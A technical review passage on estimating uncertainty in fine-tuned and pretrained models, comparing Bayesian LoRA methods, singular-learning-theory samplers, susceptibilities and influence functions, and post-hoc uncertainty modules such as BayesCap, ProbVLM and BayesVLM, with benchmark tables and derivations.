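| Method | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-14B |
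|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LoRA | 0.363 | 0.100 | 0.057 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.084 | 0.026 | 0.019 |
| Ensemble of ten LoRA adapters | 0.245 | 0.076 | 0.049 |
| Laplace-LoRA | 0.057 | 0.319 | 0.457 |
| TFB | 0.224 | 0.071 | 0.045 |
| ScalaBL | 0.122 | 0.056 | 0.039 |
| BLoB | 0.045 | 0.031 | 0.034 |

BLoB did best on the smallest model, but temperature scaling was slightly better on the two larger ones. Laplace-LoRA did worse as the models grew. On the 14B model it answered 90% of the questions correctly with an ECE of 0.457. Overconfidence can account for at most 0.10 of that calibration error, because the model was wrong only 10% of the time. Most of it must therefore come from underconfidence, which suggests that the approximate posterior was far too wide.

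Laplace-LoRA did better in other experiments. Lin and colleagues report results for Llama-2-7B on six benchmarks, and the ECE percentages on four of them were as follows:

| Method | WinoGrande (small) | ARC-Challenge | OpenBookQA | BoolQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LoRA | 30.8 | 26.1 | 9.8 | 7.4 |
| Temperature scaling | 12.8 | 4.6 | 7.2 | 2.5 |
| Laplace-LoRA | 7.8 | 7.5 | 3.5 | 1.9 |
| BLoB | 9.4 | 9.6 | 3.8 | 1.4 |
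| Bayesian-LoRA | 4.9 | 9.2 | 5.7 | 2.1 |

No method has the lowest ECE on all six, and Bayesian-LoRA has the lowest on two. It did better on a mathematics test with larger models, where it reduced the ECE from 12.2% to 5.8% for Qwen2.5-14B and from 9.0% to 6.3% for a 30-billion-parameter model, and outperformed Laplace-LoRA and BLoB on both. Lin and colleagues also trained with label smoothing, which on its own discourages probabilities near 1. Their flexible distribution made little difference to calibration on OpenBookQA, where the ECE was 5.8% with a plain Gaussian and 5.7% with the default transformation.

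In Bayesian theory, a posterior should shrink as data accumulate, so averaging over it should matter less. The results roughly matched this when Samplawski and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on nested sets of WinoGrande questions. With 160 questions, ECE was 0.264 for ordinary LoRA and 0.126 for BLoB. With 10,234 questions, it was 0.053 for LoRA and 0.035 for BLoB.

The Bayesian methods also helped when the benchmark used the model to select training questions. Each run started with ten labelled questions and repeatedly added ten more, which the Bayesian methods selected by how much their sampled networks disagreed. Most of these methods then assigned the right answers higher probabilities than the ordinary adapters did. Disagreement may have identified gaps in the fine-tuning data, but the Bayesian methods also averaged the predictions of several networks, which can improve the probabilities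 whichever questions are selected.

### Facts that fine-tuning never covered

The Eiffel Tower's city comes from pretraining, so the important test is whether an adapter's posterior measures support for facts outside the fine-tuning data. The formula suggests that it can't. If no fine-tuning example says anything about the direction $g$, then $Fg = 0$ and

$$g^\top \Sigma\, g = \frac{g^\top g}{\lambda}$$

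The variance depends only on the prior and on how sensitive the association is to the adapter. Suppose one tower's city appears in 100,000 pretraining documents and another's in only one. If the gradients for the two associations have the same length, both associations get the same variance. Raising $\lambda$ from 1 to 100 divides both standard deviations by ten, even though the evidence is unchanged.

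In practice, $F$ is rarely exactly zero along $g$, because fine-tuning on other questions constrains weights that the model also uses for the towers. $F$ then contains some information about the fine-tuning data, but still none about the pretraining documents. LoRA ensembles have the same limitation, except that their spread on such facts is likely to be too small.

The benchmarks depend heavily on pretrained knowledge. In one comparison by Samplawski and colleagues, fine-tuning raised accuracy on ARC-Challenge only from 91.2% to 91.8%, so almost all the knowledge behind the correct answers was already in the frozen weights. They describe Bayesian fine-tuning on such datasets as an expensive way to calibrate a model.

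Results on unfamiliar subjects support the same conclusion. Lin and colleagues fine-tuned on OpenBookQA and tested the model on computer science, engineering, law and health questions. Bayesian-LoRA's ECE rose from 5.7% on OpenBookQA to between 11.1% and 20.4%. Ordinary LoRA did much worse on these subjects, with an ECE between 34% and 38%. But the model answered only about 38% to 51% of the questions correctly, so almost anything that lowered its confidence would have reduced its ECE, even if the spread were no wider for facts with less support.

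### A posterior over the pretrained weights

One could instead apply the Laplace approximation or IVON to the pretrained weights and the pretraining data. This would use the right evidence, but so much text can make the approximate posterior very narrow. Suppose a model trains on two trillion tokens and each token adds, on average, one millionth of a unit of Fisher information in some direction. The tokens then add two million units in total, and with $\lambda = 1$ the standard deviation in that direction is 0.0007. Making the prior a hundred times stronger hardly changes it.

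The data add only 0.01 units in a direction that matters for just one page about a minor monument. The variance is 0.99 with $\lambda = 1$ and 0.01 with $\lambda = 100$, and the data barely affect either number. The posterior is therefore almost a point for common patterns and almost the same as the prior for the rarest facts. The data could still make a visible difference for facts in between, but finding that range would require the curvature for individual facts, which the Kronecker factors blur.

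Researchers also often adjust how much the data count by dividing the log-probability of the training data by a temperature $T$, which replaces $F$ with $F/T$. A temperature of 100 makes the spread ten times larger in the well-determined directions and leaves the others to the prior. Shen and colleagues note that changing this weighting can help when the model of the data is wrong. Web text is an obvious case because pages copy one another. If every page existed in 100 copies, $T = 100$ would correct for the duplication. But no single temperature is right for both a fact that appears in 100 copies of one page and a fact that appears in 100 independent accounts.

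There is also less reason to expect a pretrained model to be at a peak of the posterior. Developers usually stop pretraining when the computing budget runs out, and the slope of the loss may not be zero by then. If it isn't, a Gaussian centred on the checkpoint is centred away from the peak. For an association that was still getting stronger when training stopped, this error could be larger than the estimated spread.

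Good calibration on answers can't settle any of these problems, because a method can be well calibrated without having any posterior spread. Temperature scaling had an ECE of 0.019 on the 14B model, the lowest of any method in the table above, but it uses one fixed set of weights, so its posterior spread is zero for every association in the network.

The coverage test proposed above would check the spread directly. IVON and the Laplace approximation are good candidates for small models, because both can be applied to every weight. The comparison should include a baseline that adds equal noise to every weight, as TokUR does for attention. If IVON predicts the spread for rare facts no better than equal noise does, its learned variances add nothing for this purpose, even if the model's answers are well calibrated.

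## Sampling weights near a checkpoint

A Gaussian around the trained weights can badly misrepresent the posterior when two weights can change together without affecting the output. Researchers can avoid assuming a shape for the posterior by taking a random walk through the weight settings near a checkpoint, staying mostly where the network still predicts its training text well. They already use such walks to study parts of language models, such as attention heads. The studies below look for circuits and don't estimate how certain a fact is. Measuring $a(\theta)$ at each step of a walk would give a spread of values, but researchers would still have to work out what that spread means.

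### Singular models and the local learning coefficient

Statisticians call a model regular if every setting of its weights gives different predictions and the Fisher information is positive in every direction. Any other model is singular. *Patterning* (Wang and Murfet, 2026) explains that neural networks are singular because many settings of the weights compute the same function. In some directions the loss has no curvature at the checkpoint. The Laplace formula uses only the prior in those directions, so it misses that the loss may rise further out or that a flat valley may bend.

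Singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed, describes the posterior by volume instead of curvature. Let $V(\epsilon)$ be the volume of weights near the checkpoint $\theta^*$ whose loss is at most $\epsilon$ above the loss at $\theta^*$. Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, give the general rule for how this volume shrinks with $\epsilon$:

$$V(\epsilon) \approx c\,\epsilon^{\lambda}\,(-\log \epsilon)^{m-1}$$

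The exponent $\lambda$ is the local learning coefficient (LLC). The whole number $m$ affects only the logarithm, which changes slowly. In a regular model with $d$ weights, $\lambda$ is $d/2$. Each direction in weight space that the data don't constrain lowers $\lambda$.

Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, illustrate this with a loss that depends on two weights:

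$$K(u, v) = (u+v)^2$$

Raising $u$ and lowering $v$ by the same amount leaves the loss at zero. The settings with $K < \epsilon$ form a strip around the line $u = -v$, and its width is proportional to $\epsilon^{1/2}$. The strip's area within a fixed neighbourhood is therefore also proportional to $\epsilon^{1/2}$, so $\lambda = 1/2$ even though there are two weights. If the loss were $u^2 + v^2$, the settings would form a disc with area $\pi\epsilon$, and $\lambda$ would be 1. A direction in which the loss rises only as $u^4$ contributes 1/4. The LLC is a count of constrained directions in which loosely constrained ones count for less.

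Such a count doesn't measure how much evidence supports an association. If one page fixes one direction of weight space and a thousand pages fix another, each direction adds 1/2 to the count. Ji and colleagues make a similar point about causal effects with a one-weight model whose average output is $s\theta$. Its LLC is 1/2 for every nonzero $s$, but the effect of setting the weight to zero depends on $s$ and can be arbitrarily large or small.

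### Walking around a checkpoint

To estimate the LLC, researchers first define a local posterior. It favours weights with a low loss and penalises distance from the checkpoint:

$$p(\theta) \propto \exp\Big(-n\beta L_n(\theta) - \frac{\gamma}{2}\lVert \theta - \theta^* \rVert^2\Big)$$

$L_n$ is the average loss on $n$ examples, and $\beta = 1/T$ is the inverse temperature, which sets how much the data count. The localizing term, with strength $\gamma$, acts as a Gaussian prior centred on the checkpoint.

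Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD) draws approximate samples from this distribution. It starts at $\theta^*$ and repeats the update

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \frac{\eta}{2}\Big[n\beta\,\nabla L_B(\theta_t) + \gamma(\theta_t - \theta^*)\Big] + \sqrt{\eta}\;\xi_t$$

The gradient comes from a small random batch $B$, $\eta$ is the step size, and $\xi_t$ is fresh Gaussian noise. The gradient pulls the weights towards lower loss, the localizing term pulls them back to the checkpoint, and the noise pushes them away. The researcher discards some early steps and keeps the later weight settings as samples. She usually runs several walks, called chains, because successive steps are strongly correlated.

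The LLC estimate is the average rise in loss, multiplied by $n\beta$:

$$\hat\lambda = n\beta\,\big(\mathbb{E}[L_n(\theta)] - L_n(\theta^*)\big)$$

In a direction with curvature $\mu$ and no localization, the samples have variance $1/(n\beta\mu)$. They raise the loss by half the curvature times the variance, which is $1/(2n\beta)$, so the direction adds 1/2 to the estimate. With localization it adds

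$$\frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{n\beta\mu}{n\beta\mu + \gamma}$$

A direction adds 1/4 to the estimate when the data and the localizing term constrain the weights equally strongly along it. At any realistic setting, the estimate depends partly on the researcher's choice of $\beta$ and $\gamma$.

### Samplers on networks with a known answer

Mathematicians have proved that SGLD reaches the right distribution under certain conditions, but Hitchcock and Hoogland show that neural networks can violate those conditions, which limit how fast the gradient can grow. A deep linear network, for example, multiplies its input by several matrices in a row. Its loss is a polynomial whose degree is twice the number of layers, so the gradient grows too fast whenever there is more than one layer.

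Hitchcock and Hoogland therefore tested five samplers empirically on deep linear networks with up to about 100 million parameters. A deep linear network computes the same functions as a single matrix, but in many different ways, and recent mathematics gives its exact LLC. The two best samplers, RMSProp-SGLD and an Adam-like SGLD, adapt the step for each weight to the size of its recent gradients. Plain SGLD could be right on average, but many of its runs diverged at the step sizes where this happened. They prefer RMSProp-SGLD because it fails conspicuously when the step size is too large, whereas plain SGLD could return plausible but inaccurate estimates on a four-layer language model without any warning.

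These results support using samplers to measure the average rise in loss. An error bar for one association requires the sampler to be accurate in the specific directions that affect that association. The LLC adds up contributions from millions of directions, while $a(\theta)$ may depend on only a few, so a sampler could get the total nearly right and still move too far in the directions that link a tower to its city.

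### How a component responds to new data

*Structural Inference* (Baker, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses the samples to estimate how a part of the network would respond if the training data changed slightly. The idea comes from physics, where a material's magnetic susceptibility measures how strongly it responds to a magnetic field.

Suppose a small fraction $h$ of the data comes from a new source, such as legal text. The loss becomes $L + h\,\Delta L$, where $\Delta L$ is the loss on the new source minus the loss on the original data. Let $\phi(\theta)$ be any quantity computed from the weights, and $\pi(\theta)$ the prior. Its posterior average is

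$$\mathbb{E}_h[\phi] = \frac{\int \phi\; e^{-n\beta(L + h\Delta L)}\,\pi\, d\theta}{\int e^{-n\beta(L + h\Delta L)}\,\pi\, d\theta}$$

Differentiating the numerator brings down a factor of $-n\beta\Delta L$, and so does differentiating the denominator. The quotient rule then gives, at $h = 0$,

$$\frac{d}{dh}\mathbb{E}_h[\phi] = -n\beta\,\big(\mathbb{E}[\phi\,\Delta L] - \mathbb{E}[\phi]\,\mathbb{E}[\Delta L]\big)$$

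The bracket is a covariance. Dividing by $n\beta$ gives the susceptibility:

$$\chi = -\mathrm{Cov}(\phi, \Delta L)$$

The right-hand side uses only the original posterior, so a researcher can predict the response without training on the new data. If samples with a high $\phi$ tend to fit the legal text relatively well, adding legal text would give those samples more weight and raise the average of $\phi$.

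For a component $C$, such as an attention head, Baker and colleagues let only the weights of $C$ vary and set $\phi$ to the resulting rise in the overall loss. The susceptibility then measures how the component's expected contribution to the loss responds to the change in data. They also calculated the susceptibility for single tokens in context. After they subtracted each head's average, a negative value meant that changes to the head that made the token less likely also tended to raise the overall loss, as expected if the head helps predict that token.

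### What the susceptibilities separated

Baker and colleagues applied the method to a two-layer transformer with 3 million parameters, eight attention heads per layer, and no MLPs. They had trained it on part of the Pile. They took 20,000 tokens from each of several sources, computed every head's susceptibility to every token, and used principal component analysis to find the main patterns in the resulting table.

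The largest pattern was nearly the same for all heads in a layer and accounted for 95% of the variation in the first layer and 99% in the second. It mostly distinguished the beginnings of words from their ends. The next pattern accounted for only 1.8% and 0.4%, but it separated the induction circuit from the other heads. This circuit helps continue repeated text, such as by predicting "Art" after "Prior" when "Prior Art" has already appeared. The five heads that earlier ablation work had assigned to the circuit all had positive values on this pattern, while the others had negative ones. This separation appeared in all four training runs that Baker and colleagues examined.

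A third pattern was partly about closing brackets. It included three heads that earlier work had linked to bracket matching, but also one whose role was unclear.

Susceptibilities separated the induction circuit, which is good evidence that local samples contain information about how a network is organised internally. But induction applies to any repeated text and occurs throughout the Pile, and the model had no MLPs, the layers that seem to recall most facts. The experiment therefore gives little indication of how well susceptibilities would pick out the weights behind a single fact, such as a tower's location.

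Retraining is a stronger test of a predicted response. When Wang and Murfet gave more weight to the tokens most closely tied to the induction circuit, the circuit formed earlier, and giving them less weight delayed or prevented it. They also trained transformers to classify strings of brackets, a task where two algorithms fit the training data perfectly. One checks that the brackets nest correctly, and the other checks only that there are equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. When two solutions have equal loss, singular learning theory predicts posterior odds of roughly $n^{\Delta\lambda}$, where $n$ is the number of training examples and $\Delta\lambda$ is the difference in the solutions' LLCs. With 10,000 examples and a difference of 1/2, the odds favour the solution with the lower LLC by about 100 to 1. Wang and Murfet used susceptibilities to find training examples that would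 raise one algorithm's LLC, and retraining on the modified data changed the share of models that learned each algorithm.

Hitchcock, Delaney and colleagues (2026), in *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data*, confirmed a similar prediction outside language. Their transformer learned to generate grids of filled and empty cells in which a path of filled cells connects the bottom to the top. The susceptibilities suggested that the model would learn more about such paths from sparser grids, and models retrained with more of these grids did learn to make connected paths faster. These experiments test the direction of a response to changed data, but none compares the width of the local posterior with the variation among retrained models.

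### The influence of a single document

The same formula can estimate how much one training document affects an association. Classical influence functions do this by inverting the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, which has no inverse if some directions are flat. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) replaces the inverse with a covariance over samples from several SGLD chains. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) writes the influence of document $z_i$, with loss $\ell_i$, on a quantity $\phi$ as

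$$\mathrm{BIF}(z_i, \phi) = -\mathrm{Cov}(\ell_i, \phi)$$

Baker and colleagues note that this is a susceptibility to adding one example to the data. Setting $\phi = a(\theta)$ would give the influence of a page on the link between the Eiffel Tower and Paris. The influence would be positive if sampled weights that predict the page better also tend to link the two more strongly.

*Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) checked these influences in a toy model by leaving out examples one at a time, then applied the method to Pythia models trained on the Pile. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) compares two versions of a training example under the same weight samples, and reports the correlation between the example's loss and a target loss instead of their covariance. It warns against comparing absolute values across checkpoints, because each checkpoint has its own local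 posterior. This would be a problem for following the certainty of a fact through training, but not for comparing two facts at the same checkpoint.

Researchers can also measure the LLC for a single SAE feature by replacing the loss with the change in that feature's activation. In exploratory experiments on GPT-2 small, the coefficients were much higher for 500 SAE features than for 500 random directions. Holding each feature or direction at its average value and measuring the change in output separated the two groups almost as well. A higher coefficient means that more directions in the earlier layers affect the feature, so it reflects how the network computes the feature rather than how much text supports it. The result also depends on which features the SAE finds, which can change with its random seed.

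### The test on Pythia-1B

According to Ji and colleagues, later studies extended these methods to Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and to a reward model with 9 billion. Nobody had checked the results at that scale against a mechanism found by other means. Ji and colleagues did so on Pythia-1B, measuring all 144 components (eight attention heads and one MLP in each of 16 layers) at all 154 public checkpoints.

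The model had to close nested brackets of four types, which requires tracking the most recent bracket still open. The final model gave the right closing bracket the highest probability in 59.5% of cases. It often gave a higher probability to opening a new bracket, which was usually legal. Among the four closing brackets alone, it ranked the right one first 86% of the time.

Ji and colleagues first identified a circuit of 26 components by intervening on activations, without using the geometry of the loss. Some components encode the current token, others update a record of open brackets, and later ones read out the required bracket type and turn it into a prediction. Removing the part of the activations that held the record of open brackets lowered accuracy on held-out strings from 61.4% to 14.8%. Removing random subspaces of the same size left accuracy between 58% and 63%.

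They then changed the weights of one component at a time and measured how far the model's predictions moved from the original checkpoint's. They kept only small changes that left the predictions and accuracy almost unchanged, and used these to calculate each component's Fisher trace, the sum of its Fisher information over all directions. To measure each component's causal effect, they set its output to zero and recorded how much the predictions changed.

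Changes in a component's Fisher trace between neighbouring checkpoints tracked changes in its causal effect. After adjusting for the model's loss, the size of its weights and the training step, the median rank correlation across components was 0.51, and the correlation was positive for 97% of components. Most of this match came from a trend that the components shared, because the correlation was still 0.50 when Ji and colleagues replaced each component's causal effect with the median across the whole model. The correlation fell to 0.26 when they used the causal effect of a randomly chosen other component, so the trace did carry some information about individual components.

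Two other measures were more specific. One is the effect of slightly scaling a component's output. Changes in this effect had a correlation of 0.97 with changes in the causal effect, which isn't surprising because the scaling is close to a small version of the same intervention. The other is an LLC-like count of constrained directions. Its changes had a correlation of 0.47 with causal changes for components outside the bracket circuit but only 0.09 for those inside it. Ji and colleagues explain that circuit components grew stronger along directions that were already constrained, which doesn't raise the count. A fact that training reinforces could also grow stronger without raising the count.

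The eight heads in the lowest layer have similar functions, so removing all of them did far more damage than one would expect from removing each separately. The sum of their Fisher traces correlated with the sum of their separate effects (0.71), but hardly at all with the effect of removing them together (0.03).

At the final checkpoint, Ji and colleagues estimated every component's LLC with a Metropolis sampler, which accepts or rejects each proposed move so that the samples follow the intended distribution. The estimates had a rank correlation of 0.64 with causal effect on the artificial bracket strings, but only 0.16 on brackets in natural text. They hadn't identified the circuit on natural text, and had only 177 closing brackets to score there, compared with 5,493 in the artificial strings. When they changed the prior to give every weight noise of the same absolute size, instead of scaling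 the noise to each matrix, the correlations rose to 0.86 and 0.56.

### Where SGLD chains end up

The main measurements in the bracket experiments did not use SGLD because its chains left the region where the model still behaves normally. Ji and colleagues ran 48 chains with each of several settings, on the full model and on five components at four checkpoints. The table gives the median distance the weights moved, in multiples of their typical size, and the full model's loss on closing brackets at the last checkpoint.

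| Setting | Distance moved | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged checkpoint | 0 | 1.38 |
| Weak pull from the data, weak localization | 4.76 | 10.56 |
| Reference software, smaller steps | 2.96 | 0.81 |
| Reference software, larger steps | 6.88 | 3.42 |
| Very strong localization | 0.08 | 1.41 |

A loss of 10.56 is close to the 10.8 that a model would get by giving every token in its vocabulary the same probability, so measuring the Eiffel Tower's association in such a network would be pointless. With the reference software's smaller steps, the chains fine-tuned the model on the bracket examples, and the loss fell below its starting value. The LLC estimate was negative in at least 21 of 24 cases, although a real LLC cannot be negative.

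Stronger localization kept the chains close to the checkpoint, but the samples then came almost entirely from the localizing prior, so the data had almost no effect on them. To hold the weights within 5% of their typical size, Ji and colleagues needed a localization strength of about 700,000, compared with 100 in the reference settings.

These tests used plain SGLD on one model and one task, so they don't show that Baker and colleagues' chains moved as far on a much smaller model. They also don't rule out RMSProp-SGLD on larger models. Anyone who uses either method should report how far the weights moved and how well the sampled networks still predict ordinary text.

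Within the region that preserved predictions, the loss was almost exactly quadratic. With noise of 2.5% of the weights' typical size, the Fisher approximation was typically within 0.04% of the true average. Ji and colleagues found little need for corrections from singular learning theory this close to the checkpoint, although a Gaussian can fail far from it, as the theory predicts.

### Sensitivity and uncertainty

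A susceptibility says how much a quantity would change if the data changed, whereas posterior spread says how widely it varies given the data that exist. The two are related but can differ greatly. Suppose the association strength is a single weight with posterior mean $\mu$ and variance $s^2$, and a new page reports a value $y$ with loss $(y - \theta)^2/2$. The covariance formula then gives the page's influence as

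$$-\mathrm{Cov}(\ell, a) = s^2\,(y - \mu)$$

A page's influence on an association is the association's variance multiplied by how far the page disagrees with the current average. A page that disagrees by 1 with a well-supported association (variance 0.01) has an influence of 0.01, the same as a page that disagrees by 0.02 with a poorly supported one (variance 0.5). A page that agrees exactly has no influence on either. A correlation makes the two associations even harder to distinguish, because it divides by the spread we want to measure.

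The infinitesimal jackknife turns sensitivities into a measure of uncertainty by adding up the squared influence of every training example. The sum estimates how much the posterior average would vary if someone collected the data again. Giordano and Broderick worked out a Bayesian version, which Baker and colleagues cite. If $n$ independent pages report a value with noise variance 1 and the prior is flat, the sum is $(n-1)/n^2$ on average, while the right answer is $1/n$. These are 0.0099 and 0.01 for 100 pages, but 0 and 1 for one page. The method therefore fails for the most uncertain facts. The model fits a single page perfectly, so a tiny change in that page's weight has no effect, even though a different page would have given a different answer.

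### Turning the samples into an error bar

A direct estimate would use the variance of $a(\theta)$ over the samples instead of a covariance with the loss. At each retained step, the researcher would compute the score for "Paris" minus the score for "Rome", averaged over many phrasings. The variance can measure support from the training data only if $L_n$ is computed on that data. Ji and colleagues' loss compares the moved weights with the checkpoint's own predictions, so it measures how far the weights can move before the model behaves differently. That distance would be the same for a true fact and a memorised error that the model produces with equal confidence.

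The sampler can also miss rare facts. A chain of 10,000 steps with 32 sequences per step covers 320,000 sequences. If the training text has 146 million sequences and only three of them say which city a minor monument is in, the chain has about a 0.7% chance of including any of the three. It would usually sample weights as if no page supported the association. The researcher could include those pages in every batch and reduce their weight to compensate, but she would have to find them first.

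The temperature also needs a justification. In the reference settings that Ji and colleagues tested, $\beta$ was $1/\log n$, following the theory behind the LLC estimate, and $n$ was 5,475 scored brackets, so $n\beta$ was 636. For a model trained on 300 billion tokens, an ordinary posterior that treats each token as one observation would have an $n\beta$ of 300 billion. Using 636 instead would make the standard deviation about 22,000 times too large in directions that the data determine. The LLC estimate multiplies the rise in loss by $n\beta$, which largely cancels the effect of this choice, but a standard deviation of $a(\theta)$ has no such correction.

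Localization has the opposite effect. In the earlier example, a link's strength is the product of two weights, both equal to 1, and 100 observations determine the product. With a prior variance of 1 for each weight, the variance of the product is about 0.01. If localization holds each weight to a standard deviation of 0.1, the variance falls to 0.0067. At a standard deviation of 0.01 it falls to 0.0002, and nearly all the apparent certainty comes from the researcher's choice of radius.

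A researcher could use retrained models to test whether any combination of temperature and radius works. They could sample around one of the smaller PolyPythias and, for half of a list of facts, choose the settings that best match the variation across the other nine runs. They could then apply the coverage test to those settings on the other half. The comparison would reflect only differences in seeds unless it also included runs trained on different samples of the documents.

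Even a perfect local sampler will miss variation between distant solutions. In Wang and Murfet's bracket task, some networks learned to check nesting and others only compared counts, so they classify strings such as ")(" differently. A short sampling chain started at one network would probably reach only weights that give the same answer. Suppose half of the runs have an association strength of 3 and the other half −1, with a local standard deviation of 0.2 around each. A researcher who samples around one network will report 0.2, but the standard deviation across all runs is about 2. She could detect the larger spread by starting chains from several independently trained networks, but that requires the extra training that local sampling was supposed to avoid.

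## Uncertainty modules added to a frozen network

Sampling weights near a checkpoint takes many steps of computation and can still produce the wrong spread. Another approach takes less computation. It keeps the weights fixed and trains a small second network to predict uncertainty from what the large network computes. BayesCap, which the Twente assignment suggested adapting, does this for networks that process images. It learns by comparing the large network's outputs with the right answers, but there are no right answers for a language model's hidden states. An adapted version would need a substitute, and the choice of substitute determines which kind of uncertainty it measures.

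### How BayesCap works

Upadhyay, Karthik and colleagues (2022), in *BayesCap*, start with a trained network that turns one image into another, such as a blurry photograph into a sharp one. The network stays frozen, and its output for an input $x$ is $\hat y$. BayesCap receives only $\hat y$. For each pixel, it outputs a copy $\tilde y$ of the value, a scale $\alpha$ and a shape $\beta$. These define a generalized Gaussian distribution for the true value $y$:

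$$p(y) = \frac{\beta}{2\alpha\,\Gamma(1/\beta)}\, e^{-(|y-\tilde y|/\alpha)^{\beta}}, \qquad \sigma^2 = \frac{\alpha^2\,\Gamma(3/\beta)}{\Gamma(1/\beta)}$$

Here $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions, and $\sigma^2$ is the variance. The distribution is an ordinary bell curve when $\beta = 2$. A smaller $\beta$ makes very large errors more likely.

BayesCap trains on images for which the researchers have the true version $y$. It minimises the sum over pixels of

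$$\lambda\,|\tilde y - \hat y|^2 + \left(\frac{|\tilde y - y|}{\alpha}\right)^{\beta} - \log\frac{\beta}{\alpha} + \log\Gamma(1/\beta)$$

The term with $\lambda$ keeps the copy close to the frozen network's output. The other terms penalise BayesCap when the true value is improbable under its predicted distribution. Upadhyay and colleagues start with $\lambda = 10$ and reduce it during training, so BayesCap learns to copy the output before it learns the distribution's scale and shape.

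The copying is essential because $\sigma^2$ describes errors around $\tilde y$, which are the frozen network's errors only if $\tilde y$ matches $\hat y$. When Upadhyay and colleagues removed the copying term in a supplementary experiment, the calibration error on one test rose from 0.028 to 0.34. Calibration error here is the average gap between predicted variance and actual squared error, after sorting the predictions into bins of similar variance.

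BayesCap was tested on four tasks. The table compares its calibration error with that of a network trained from scratch to predict its own variance, and with that of the best of six methods that perturb the input or switch off random units.

| Task | BayesCap | Trained from scratch | Best perturbation method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharpening low-resolution photographs (BSD100) | 0.028 | 0.057 | 0.61 |
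| Removing motion blur | 0.038 | 0.076 | 0.44 |
| Filling in missing regions | 0.011 | 0.059 | 0.63 |
| Converting one type of MRI scan to another | 0.029 | 0.036 | 0.38 |

BayesCap did best on every task, although its variances correlated at only 0.32 to 0.68 with the actual squared errors. Some of its advantage comes from using a flexible distribution, the generalized Gaussian. When Upadhyay and colleagues gave the network trained from scratch the same distribution, its error on BSD100 fell from 0.057 to 0.033. BayesCap also trained 3 to 5 times faster than that network and left image quality unchanged.

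Despite its name, BayesCap has no distribution over weights. Upadhyay and colleagues aim to capture aleatoric uncertainty, but the squared error also includes the frozen network's mistakes. Suppose the true value of a pixel averages 5 with a variance of 1, and the frozen network outputs 3. The expected squared error is $1 + 2^2 = 5$, and better training of the frozen network could remove 4 of that. BayesCap can learn the total from similar images, but not how much of it comes from the pixel's variance and how much from the frozen network's mistakes.

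BayesCap also assumes that the output retains enough information about the input, a limitation listed in its paper. A sharpened photograph still shows what was in the blurry one, but the word "Paris" retains almost nothing of the prompt. A model would give that same answer whether asked for the location of the Eiffel Tower or of an obscure tower in the same city. A version for language models would therefore have to read hidden states.

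### Distributions over embeddings

The closest precedents use vision-language models. CLIP, for example, has one encoder for images and one for text. Each produces a vector called an embedding, and training places the embeddings of matching images and captions close together.

*ProbVLM* (Upadhyay, Karthik and colleagues, 2023) attaches a small adapter to each frozen encoder. Like BayesCap, the adapter outputs the mean, scale and shape of a distribution for every coordinate of the embedding. One term of its loss makes the original embedding probable under this distribution, and another makes the embedding of the matching image or caption probable. A caption such as "a bird on a branch" fits many photographs, so its distribution has to be wide enough to cover them. This uncertainty is aleatoric because it comes from the ambiguity of the caption.

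ProbVLM also computes a variance that it calls epistemic, by switching off random units in the adapter and measuring how much the adapter's mean changes. The encoders stay fixed, so this variance measures how uncertain the adapter is, not how well the 400 million training pairs determined CLIP's weights.

To test calibration, Upadhyay and colleagues sorted searches into levels of uncertainty and checked whether accuracy fell steadily as uncertainty rose. A score of 1 means a perfectly steady fall. On the COCO photographs, ProbVLM with CLIP scored 0.93 for finding captions that match an image, but only 0.10 for finding images that match a caption.

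*Probabilistic Embeddings for Frozen Vision-Language Models* (Venkataramanan, Bodesheim and Denzler, 2025) repeated the caption test and got 0.14 for ProbVLM instead of 0.93. It ranked search results by the distance between distributions, which may explain part of the difference. The measure is also coarse. The rank correlations it reports for its simplest baseline are all multiples of 0.1, which suggests only five levels. Five levels in random order would give a correlation of −0.9 or lower about 4% of the time.

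GroVE treats each matching image and caption as coming from a single point in a space of only 5 or 10 dimensions. Two Gaussian processes map this point to the image embedding and the text embedding. A Gaussian process is a distribution over functions, and its predictions have low variance near its training examples and high variance elsewhere. For a new embedding, GroVE searches for the point that best explains it and averages the variance of the prediction at that point over all coordinates.

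The table gives GroVE's calibration scores alongside those of a much simpler measure, the cosine distance between the image and text embeddings.

| Model and search | GroVE, COCO | Cosine distance, COCO | GroVE, birds | Cosine distance, birds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, finding captions | 0.79 | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.00 |
| CLIP, finding images | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.49 | −0.06 |
| BLIP, finding captions | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.54 | −0.07 |
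| BLIP, finding images | 0.22 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.02 |

GroVE helps most on bird species, which Venkataramanan and colleagues say are less common in the encoders' training data than the everyday objects in COCO. Its variance reflects both the ambiguity of the input and a lack of similar examples in the data used to fit GroVE. A subject that is common in CLIP's training data can therefore still get a high variance if it is missing from GroVE's training set.

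### A posterior over the last layer

Baumann, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Post-Hoc Probabilistic Vision-Language Models*, measure uncertainty about the encoders' own weights. Their method, BayesVLM, needs no added network. Each encoder ends with a matrix $P$ that turns features $\phi$ into the embedding $g = P\phi$. They apply the Kronecker-factored Laplace approximation to this matrix in both encoders and keep all earlier layers fixed. The covariance of an embedding is then

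$$\mathrm{Cov}(g) = \big(\phi^\top \tilde A^{-1} \phi\big)\,\tilde B^{-1}$$

where $\tilde A$ records how features vary together, $\tilde B$ records the curvature of the loss at the embedding, and both include the prior. The bracket is the same kind of familiarity measure that ROME uses for subjects. The Kronecker factoring has the same drawback here as before, because two inputs can differ in how uncertain their embeddings are overall, but not in which directions are uncertain.

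CLIP classifies an image by its cosine similarity to a caption for each class, so Baumann and colleagues carry the variance through to this similarity. If $\mu_g$ and $\mu_h$ are the mean embeddings of the image and caption, and $\sigma_g^2$ and $\sigma_h^2$ their variances, the expected similarity is approximately

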